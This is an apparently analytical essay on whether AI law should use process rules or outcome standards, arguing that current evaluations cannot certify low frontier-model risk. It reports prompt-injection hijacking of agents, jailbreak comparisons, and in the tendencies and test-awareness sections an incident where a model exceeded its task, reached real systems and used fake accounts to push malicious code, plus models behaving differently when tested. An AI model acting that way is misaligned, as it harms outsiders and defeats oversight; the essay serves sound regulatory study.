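# Process Rules and Outcome Standards in AI Regulation: The Role of Immature Evaluation Science

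## What is the difference between regulating a process and regulating an outcome?

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence regulate how a developer manages risk. They require the company to write a safety plan, test its models, keep records and report serious incidents. Few set a limit on the risk a model may pose. Lawmakers regulating food, chemicals, aviation and cars have long faced the same choice between governing a firm's conduct and governing its results. Scholars of those fields worked out most of the concepts now needed to debate AI regulation.

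### Three kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule names the action or the equipment. For example, *General requirements for all machines*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires employers to guard fan blades that turn less than seven feet above the floor, with openings in the guard no larger than half an inch. An inspector can check this with a tape measure. The employer has no choice of method, and even a better-designed device would break the rule if its openings were wider.

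A process rule lets the firm choose its equipment but requires it to manage risk systematically, by planning, testing, documenting and reporting. Scholars usually call this management-based regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls*, a US food manufacturer must prepare and carry out a written food safety plan. The plan must include a hazard analysis, controls against the hazards, a supplier programme, a recall plan, and procedures for monitoring the controls, correcting failures and verifying that the whole plan works. These requirements leave the firm to work out values such as oven temperatures for its own product.

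An outcome standard fixes the result and leaves the means to the firm. For example, the EU limits a diesel passenger car to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under Euro 6, down from 180 under Euro 5 (*Euro 5 Emission Limits*). The carmaker may meet the limit with a catalyst, a different engine or anything else that works. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a shipbuilder to make the ship tight.

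Some outcome standards are much more precise than others. Coglianese and Nash compare a railway rule requiring that trackside plants not become a fire hazard with one requiring that they stay three feet from the track. The second is more precise because anyone can measure the distance, whereas inspectors may disagree about what counts as a fire hazard.

Regulators often describe process rules as "performance-based" because these rules, like outcome standards, leave firms room to choose. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, treats this as a mistake because requiring a firm to run a management system prescribes actions, and the firm can perform all of them without reaching any particular level of safety.

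### When each kind suits

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of the choice. It sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Process rules apply when the firm plans, prescriptive rules when it acts, and outcome standards when it produces output, which includes harm to others. If a government could research, write and enforce rules at no cost, any of the three would work. It could write a technical code covering every detail, or calculate the exact social cost of each harm and charge the firm for it. Because this work takes money and knowledge, the choice depends on two conditions.

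An outcome standard works only where the government can measure what it cares about accurately and at acceptable cost. Coglianese and Lazer accept any proxy that tracks the result closely. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the process, without a detector on the chimney. The choice between regulating process and outcome also depends on how much firms differ from one another and change over time. The government can find a good method once and prescribe it to every firm if their operations are similar and the technology is stable, but a single method suits few firms when they vary or keep changing.

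| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Prescriptive rule or outcome standard | Outcome standard |
| **Results costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Process rule |

Process rules are therefore most justified where neither alternative works well. Meat inspection is an example. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that detects microbes poorly. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant charts its production, finds the points at which it can control a hazard, sets its own limit for each point, monitors it, and takes corrective action when a reading passes the limit. The reasoning is that a firm knows its operations better than any official,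 and that requiring it to plan puts that knowledge to use.

Coglianese and Lazer are right to call the benefits potential, because a firm that feels no pressure can write a good plan and leave the expensive parts undone. A Massachusetts law requires large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing them and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but firms do not have to follow the plans, and the public cannot see them.

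Their account is also limited as an explanation of real laws. It is a theory of which rule would work best, and it assumes, in a footnote, a government that wants to make socially optimal decisions. It can show that a process rule was sensible in given conditions, but not that a legislature chose the rule for that reason, since an industry that wanted an undemanding law might have lobbied for the same text. There is also little evidence on how the kinds of rule compare in practice. Coglianese and Nash searched in 2003 for systematic studies comparing outcome standards with the alternatives and found none, and fifteen years later the National Academies still described such research as lacking.

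### Limits before release and liability after harm

A government can apply an outcome standard before a product reaches the public, by making release depend on meeting a limit, or after the product has hurt somebody, by holding the firm legally responsible. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classes both emission limits and liability for oil spills as outcome rules because they specify what to avoid without prescribing a method. Advance standards and liability differ greatly in what they require the authorities to know.

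An advance standard requires a prediction. For a car, the authority measures the exhaust in a test and infers that the car will behave in much the same way on the road. This inference is small, but it can still fail. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, and The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* uses the case to show how firms can exploit the freedom an outcome standard gives them. Firms may also satisfy the test while defeating its purpose, as a school does when it teaches to the exam.

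Rare disasters require far more inference. A regulator can measure a smokestack's emissions continuously, but it must rely on simulation to judge the meltdown risk of a reactor that has never had one. Coglianese and Nash report on a 2002 workshop in Washington where regulators and researchers discussed this problem. So many factors contribute to a rare event that no model covers every scenario. The modeller has to make assumptions about human behaviour, such as how people react to a fire alarm, and value judgements about what counts as acceptable. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm arranges its data and models until its own design looks safe. Others defended probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance and severity of each possible failure, arguing that agencies must decide under uncertainty anyway and may as well do it systematically.

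Near misses happen more often than disasters, so regulators could measure them instead. The National Academies see value in collecting data on near misses but caution that they may not track major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable limit, which would make them too loose a proxy in Coglianese and Lazer's terms.

Liability shifts the task of prediction from the regulator to the firm, which must guess what it might one day owe. The court looks at the past, establishing that harm occurred, that the product caused it and that the law holds this firm responsible. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that decide between liability and prior regulation: whether the state or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Regulation works less well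 when the state knows little about the risk. Liability works less well when firms expect to escape a lawsuit or to go bankrupt before paying in full. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. The National Academies add that liability may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

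### Frontier models, evaluations and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The same model can help write an essay, fix a bug or commit fraud, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. US state laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The harms from these models that most concern lawmakers are severe and rare, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, so regulators have hardly any past disasters from which to estimate how often such harms will occur.

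An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers may give the model exam questions or a task on a computer, or compare people who have its help with people who do not. The result is usually a score, which does not directly measure risk. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, discusses a 2023 exercise by Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and were given the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Today's models are far stronger than those chatbots, so this finding does not show how dangerous models are now. Regulators still need such comparisons to know how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

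A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it assesses severe risks, what limits it sets and how it will respond when a model reaches one. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Much as in a meat plant's hazard plan, the company names a danger, picks a warning level, tests for it and commits to a safeguard. Because the company chooses that level, a law that requires developers to have a framework is a process rule, however many thresholds the framework contains. If the law also requires the developer to follow its framework, the rule is stricter than the Massachusetts one, but the state has still not fixed a result.

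### Where the kinds mix

Few statutes use only one kind of rule. The US section on machines prescribes the half-inch opening for fans, but it also sets an outcome standard for dangerous machines that no specific standard covers, requiring the guard to keep every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone while the machine runs. A meat plant can break the law by having an inadequate plan or by shipping contaminated meat under a plan that looked adequate. US rules for passenger trains prescribe a type of crash-absorbing design and set the amount of impact it must absorb in a test.

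Duties to test are the easiest to misclassify, because tests produce numbers and numbers look like outcomes. The National Academies count a duty to "conduct certain observations or measurements" as a rule about means, whereas a requirement that protective equipment pass a fire test is partly a rule about ends. The food code's testing duty is a rule about means. A manufacturer must, where appropriate, test its products for pathogens and have a written procedure for dealing with any it finds, but the duty to test does not set a result the products must achieve.

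The same distinction applies in AI law. Suppose a statute requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the result. This is a process rule, because the developer complies by testing and publishing, whatever the score. It becomes an outcome standard if the legislature also bans the sale of models that score above a set value. A ban on releasing any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" would also be an outcome standard, of the loose kind that Coglianese and Nash illustrate with the fire hazard beside the railway. Somebody would still have to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

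### The hypothesis and what would test it

The hypothesis here is that lawmakers govern frontier AI through process rules because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well enough to certify that it stays below a limit. Certifying means stating, on evidence a regulator could defend in court, that a model meets a defined condition. Coglianese came close to this view in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He thought regulators were unlikely, in many cases, to develop performance tests for algorithms that are clear enough to monitor, but his main reason for preferring process rules was the variety of AI's uses. Guha and colleagues also point to the lack of technical consensus on standards and metrics. Both works address what is feasible, and Guha and colleagues expressly leave politics aside, so neither settles why legislatures chose process rules.

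The hypothesis makes two claims, that measurement is too weak to support outcome standards and that this weakness explains why legislators chose process rules, and each needs its own evidence. Evaluations that cannot rule out a dangerous ability, or whose results vary with the tester's effort, would support the first claim. Drafting records would support the second if they showed that legislators dropped a limit because no test could determine whether a system met it. So would outcome standards that survive in areas of AI law where measurement is reliable.

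Several findings would count against the view that governments use process rules because evaluation science is immature. Industry pressure might have removed a limit from a bill while the science stayed the same. Governments with access to the same evaluations might have written very different rules, or used process rules even for things that are easy to measure. Lawmakers may also have stalled on how safe is safe enough, a question Coglianese raises, which is a value judgment that even perfect measurement would not settle. Liability offers another test because it doesn't require predicting harm. If a legislature rejected both liability and advance limits, it must have had some other reason, unless tracing a harm back to a model is as hard as predicting it.

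## What can current evaluations establish about a model's risk?

An advance outcome standard, which a frontier model would have to meet before release, would need a test whose result a regulator could defend in court. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run four main kinds of evaluation that might provide such a test. These measure what a model can do, how much it helps people with a dangerous task, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how it tends to behave. Any of them can give strong evidence that a model is dangerous in some respect, but they give much weaker evidence that it is safe, which is the evidence the standard depends on.

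### Capability tests

A capability test gives the model a task and scores the attempt. Multiple-choice exams are the cheapest kind. To test hacking skills, testers also use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must retrieve protected data from a practice system, and cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to cross.

A model's success on a test nearly proves that it has the ability being tested, once the tester has ruled out leaked answers and faulty scoring. Kovacs reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range, or simulated network, yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. This is enough to conclude, without statistics, that these models can attack a network of that kind. Whether they could also attack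 a company's real network depends on how closely the range resembles one.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have brought it out. Testers try to bring out an ability by rewriting prompts, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or training the model further, which is called elicitation. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a failed run may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software, and that details as small as the spacing of a prompt can shift a score considerably. Testers also often use only a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, a weakness raised in July at a meeting of the research organisation FAR.AI, according to its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). A failed test therefore shows only that a particular tester did not find the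 ability with the set-up and budget used.

El Filali and Bedar also argue that a single correct output proves nothing about an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, because people depend on it to work predictably. This is right for systems people want to rely on, but one success can be enough when the ability is dangerous. If a model completes an attack on 10% of its tries and the tries are independent, a criminal who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

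If a model falls far short of a task even with good tools and further training, testers can still conclude that a little more effort by somebody else probably won't close the gap. This argument weakens as scores rise and stops working once the model passes. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research have saturated, meaning the models now score too near the top for the tests to register further progress. Saturation does not prove that the models are dangerous, but it removes the simplest argument that they are not. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own document of that month, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but with less conviction.

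### Trials of how much a model helps people

A model's exam score doesn't account for its users, who may ask the wrong questions or fail to carry out good advice. Some testers therefore run trials in which they randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups internet access and only one group the model, and compare how well each does at a task related to the danger. Researchers call the difference "uplift". Measuring it requires a comparison group, which the MIT chatbot exercise lacked, so Guha and colleagues had to use Wikipedia for comparison.

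A large difference in a well-run trial is good evidence that the model helps, but small differences are easy to miss. Suppose that 5 of 50 people complete the task with the internet alone, and 8 of 50 with the model. The success rate rises from 10% to 16%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +19 percentage points. This result is consistent with the model giving no help or nearly tripling the success rate. The testers would need about 490 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 16%.

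Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they substitute a written plan or a harmless laboratory procedure. Somebody then has to judge how well success at the substitute predicts success at making a weapon. Participants may have less time and motivation than a determined attacker, in which case the trial understates the danger. By the time a long trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model.

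The method works better when researchers can safely produce the outcome itself. For example, AISI has studied AI persuasion through large-scale experiments. Researchers can measure the effect directly by asking people their opinion before and after a conversation with an AI, and they can recruit enough people to detect a small effect.

### Attacks on safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add automated filters (classifiers) that screen inputs and outputs. In red-teaming, testers attack these safeguards. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, and the developer can usually reproduce the attack and try to fix the hole. Finding these holes is probably the most useful thing that testing before release does. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but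 it depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model.

Whether an attack fails depends on the attacker's skill as well as the strength of the safeguard. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), demonstrated this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Hijacking means hiding instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The strongest attack in an existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model was the same throughout, but a regulator who saw only the 11% figure would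 have thought the agent fairly safe.

Red-teamers can report how many hours or how much money an attack took. This is meaningful because a safeguard that takes skilled people weeks to break will stop most casual offenders. But the figure holds only for the methods known when the test was done, and the time required can fall to minutes once somebody publishes a working attack.

The safeguard also has to be running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that a gap in a classifier relating to chemical and biological risks had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Red-teaming a working filter would not have revealed the gap.

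### Tests of a model's tendencies

A model that can hack a company may never do so unless someone asks it to. Tests of tendencies, also called alignment evaluations, examine what a model does when its instructions leave room for harmful behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches. Static evaluations test the model in fixed scenarios that cover known risks. Monitoring examines what it does during training and in actual use. In adversarial auditing, investigators search for conditions that bring out bad behaviour.

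As with abilities, a bad result is more conclusive than a good one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5, in which the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

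These runs prove that the tendency exists, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%, and that range applies only to the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the testers ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The rate among ordinary customers could be far lower. Estimating it would require testing under ordinary conditions, where failures may be so rare that the main difficulty is running enough trials.

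### How many clean trials a limit would need

Suppose that a regulator wants to cap how often a model does something harmful, such as deleting a user's files without permission. Testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

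(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean about 1,000 failures daily.

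| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7% | 70 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on the harm they cause. That number may be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but plainly not if they give usable help with a biological weapon.

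A developer can also fail this test with a model that meets the limit. A model with a true failure rate of one in ten million is ten times better than the limit, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to be nearly 60 times better than the limit. A regulator could allow one failure and raise the total to about 4.7 million trials to support the same bound.

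Running three million trials is realistic when the answers are short and a computer can grade them. An agent that works for four hours on each task would need 12 million hours of running time, or about 1,370 years. Testers can run many copies at once, but they must pay for all of them, and a person or a program must check the results. If the checker catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, because a test with no recorded failures may still include some that the checker missed.

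Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It found three incidents, and a fourth turned up in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider search provides far better evidence than the first, but it does not amount to 481 million trials, because many of the transcripts came from work in which such an incident could hardly have occurred.

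### Attackers and changing use

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and drawn at random from the situations the model will encounter in use. Software tests seldom meet these conditions. Testers often write a few thousand scenarios and run each many times, and runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. If 3,000 scenarios are run 1,000 times each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard correction from survey statistics reduces the three million trials to the equivalent of about 30,000 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from one in a million to one in 10,000.

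Attackers undermine the assumption more, because they do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion got past a model's safeguards and produced instructions for a nerve agent, random testing would almost never find it. An attacker would search for it, adjusting each attempt based on the last, and could reuse it once found. If the attacker posted it online, thousands of others could use it too. The regulator would need to know how long a capable person takes to find such a prompt, which random trials do not measure, however many the testers run. All copies of a model also share the same weakness, so one discovery affects every customer at once. Cars of the same design can share a defect too, but drivers rarely search for the exact conditions that trigger it.

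Ordinary use also changes as customers connect models to new tools and give them longer jobs, and as developers update the models. A clean record on last year's tasks puts a bound on failures only at those tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not captured, which appeared when some of its staff began using a model trained to work for long periods. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The designers of the earlier tests had not thought of these failures, though nothing suggests the tests were careless, and the model's persistence over a long job gave it more chances to do something unwanted.

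### Test awareness

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run differently on the road, but a model can recognise a test without anyone having intended it, because test scenarios often look artificial. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, now regularly discuss test awareness. OpenAI states that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests based on behaviour, and refers to work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

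Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at rate *p* in the rest. Testers will observe a failure rate of (1 − *a*)*p*, and the upper bound on *p* from *n* clean trials becomes 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound is ten times looser. If it recognises all of them, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Nobody knows *a* precisely. Testers can count remarks about being in a test in the model's written reasoning, but the count is likely to be too low because awareness could affect behaviour without appearing there.

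The uncertainty has already led Anthropic and AISI to disagree about a result. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when the two organisations examined the behaviour seen in the hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum reports that they differ on whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. The cause matters to a regulator because only an improvement from better training would carry over to real use.

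More realistic tests would help to separate them, but can put outsiders at risk. AISI had given agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have, and the agents used it against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A tightly sealed test protects outsiders, but a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

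### Whether tests measure the right thing

Even a large and honest set of trials can have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For a regulator, this depends on whether the available tests cover the risks named in the law and whether a high or low score means what it appears to mean.

EU law obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for systemic risk, and a Code of Practice lists abilities and tendencies to consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) studied how well benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover that list. They chose six benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in all, from those cited in five large developers' public documents. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sort each question into the EU categories and checked its sorting against that of human experts on 597 questions.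 Agreement was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, the abilities most relevant to humans losing control of a system. Only 31 questions dealt with hacking and 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. More than 100,000 were classed as testing for "hallucination", or stating false things as facts. Most of those came from a general-knowledge exam on which any wrong answer counted as a hallucination, although a model can answer wrongly without making anything up.

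The finding covers only six well-known public benchmarks, most of them built to measure general knowledge and reasoning. The six don't include the tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that OpenAI and Anthropic both used and that Prandi and colleagues listed in their own survey. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but argue that the public cannot use these to hold anybody to account. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four main systemic risks, including loss of control. Some tests for these abilities therefore exist, but Prandi and colleagues do show that the scores developers quoted most often were nearly useless as evidence about the gravest risks.

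A test on the right subject can still give a misleading score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews evaluations of AI agents, including an earlier study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. On one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Other work replaced human customers with simulated ones and found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. A legal limit of, say, 80% would be hard to defend if the same agent could score 76% with one simulator and 85% with another.

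Grading adds another source of error. Many evaluators use a language model to judge the results. They should report how well this judge agrees with people or with other judges, after correcting for chance agreement. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no such figure. He selected the papers by hand, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field, but the sample included prominent work.

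Caban also models how these errors combine. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when its makers write the tasks, 80% when they simulate the users and 75% when they grade, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. He calls the model heuristic, and a regulator shouldn't take the 42% literally, because validity has no agreed unit and the multiplication assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. The model is more useful for showing that careful grading cannot make up for badly chosen tasks, since several judges may agree perfectly on a score that measures the wrong thing.

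### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Since no single test is enough, the most careful assessments combine many kinds of evidence in a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the most detailed that a developer has published. Its case on misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that developers did not intend, rests on several claims. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows of would do little harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of what remained. The report rates the risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The limitations it lists include the possibility that hidden abilities are stronger, and test awareness more common, than Anthropic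 believes.

METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good tendencies. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

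This reasoning is sensible, and it shows how much the case for safety depends on capability tests. If a model cannot carry out a long act of sabotage without being caught, its tendencies matter less. But this argument will no longer hold once models are capable enough. Evidence about tendencies and safeguards would then have to replace it, and the reviewers found that evidence inadequate. A regulator could use the reviewers' judgment to decide what to examine more closely, but it could hardly rely on their best guess to certify that a model meets a risk limit, especially when they doubted that the method would have revealed a problem.

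The review was also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing.

METR got much more access for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The risk is that largely automated AI research could advance faster than people can control it. In May, METR had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its rating of this risk as "very low" (METR, 2026). In November, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). So even with unusually good access, outside evaluators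 could not confidently determine whether the models had crossed a written threshold.

Readers cannot check most of that evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A government could solve this access problem by law, since regulators in other industries routinely examine trade secrets. But access would not settle how to interpret the evidence. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together.

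### Where measurement works

Frequent failures are easy to measure. If a model answers roughly 5% of a defined set of questions wrongly, about 1,800 randomly chosen questions are enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. Developers can use this method to measure factual errors, refusals of harmless requests, and differences in how a model treats groups of people, though someone must still decide what counts as an error and which questions represent real use. A regulator could enforce a limit on such a rate for a specified version and use of the model. Weak measurement is therefore a poor reason to avoid outcome standards for AI in general, but a better one where the harm is rare, deliberate or unprecedented.

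Of the severe risks, testers measure hacking ability best, mainly because a computer can verify whether the model retrieved the flag. Testers can also compare models over time. AISI tested leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, against the largest companies' closed models. It found that the recent GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This comparison is relevant to policy, and it holds even if the tests understate what every model can do, as long as they do so by similar amounts.

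In September 2025, CAISI compared models' safeguards in the same way. Using a common technique for getting around refusals, its testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. Small errors in the test are unlikely to explain a difference that large. As the hijacking experiment showed, the 8% is much less informative on its own, because a better attack might have produced a much higher figure.

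However, even good measurements become less informative as models improve. Once models beat the hardest range available, testers can no longer use it to rank them or see how far beyond it they could go, and have to build a harder one. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that AISI published guidance in October on gaps in how the field trains and evaluates frontier models. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes work at the Alignment Research Center, still at the research stage, that aims to avoid sampling altogether by estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from a model's internal workings, without having to observe one.

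### What a regulator could certify

The table applies to a stated version of a model. "Suffices" means the evidence would be enough to certify the claim, which is a higher standard than being useful to a developer or an investigator.

| Claim | Best available method | Does it suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can perform a named dangerous task | A successful, recorded test with checks for leaked answers and scoring errors | Yes, for the task tested |
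| The model cannot perform that task | Strong elicitation by independent testers, including tools and further training | Only provisionally, and only if the model falls far short |
| One model is better at the task than another | The same test with comparable effort on both | Usually, until the models saturate the test |
| The model makes a common kind of error less than 5% of the time | A random sample from a defined use, with checked grading | Yes, for that use |
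| The model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task | A randomised trial on a safe substitute | For large effects, if the substitute is a good one; small effects need very large trials |
| Somebody can break the safeguards | Red-teaming that produces a repeatable attack | Yes |
| Nobody can break the safeguards | Long red-teaming by skilled teams | No; it shows only what known methods cost |
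| A harmful failure occurs in fewer than one in a million ordinary uses | At least three million independent clean trials that resemble real use | Possible for short tasks with reliable grading; rarely practical for long ones, and not valid against attackers |
| The model has no severe hidden tendency | Scenario tests, adversarial auditing and monitoring together | No; test awareness and untried conditions remain |
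| The risk of catastrophe is below a stated number | A structured argument from all the evidence, with outside review | No; it can inform a judgment but does not yield a defensible number |

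## What does EU law ask of AI developers, and what can be checked?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a frontier model to assess the model's risk, reduce it, and explain to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Act does not require anyone to certify that the risk is below a stated number. The Office can readily check whether a developer ran its tests and reported them. Checking whether the developer drew the right conclusion is much harder, and the Act gives the Office no level of risk to compare the conclusion with.

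### The duties in Article 55

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes specifically from the most capable models, could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

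*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

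None of these duties specifies a result that developers must achieve. Reducing a risk by a tenth counts as mitigating it, as does halving it. The word "adequate" comes closest to an outcome standard, but it is as vague as the rule against fire hazards beside a railway. The evaluation duty also assumes that standardised protocols exist, but developers still choose or build their own tests for the most serious risks.

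### Why a voluntary code supplies the detail

EU product laws usually state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) explains that this keeps the legislation technology-neutral and slower to go out of date. No harmonised standard existed for frontier models when the Act passed, so Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice until one is published. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

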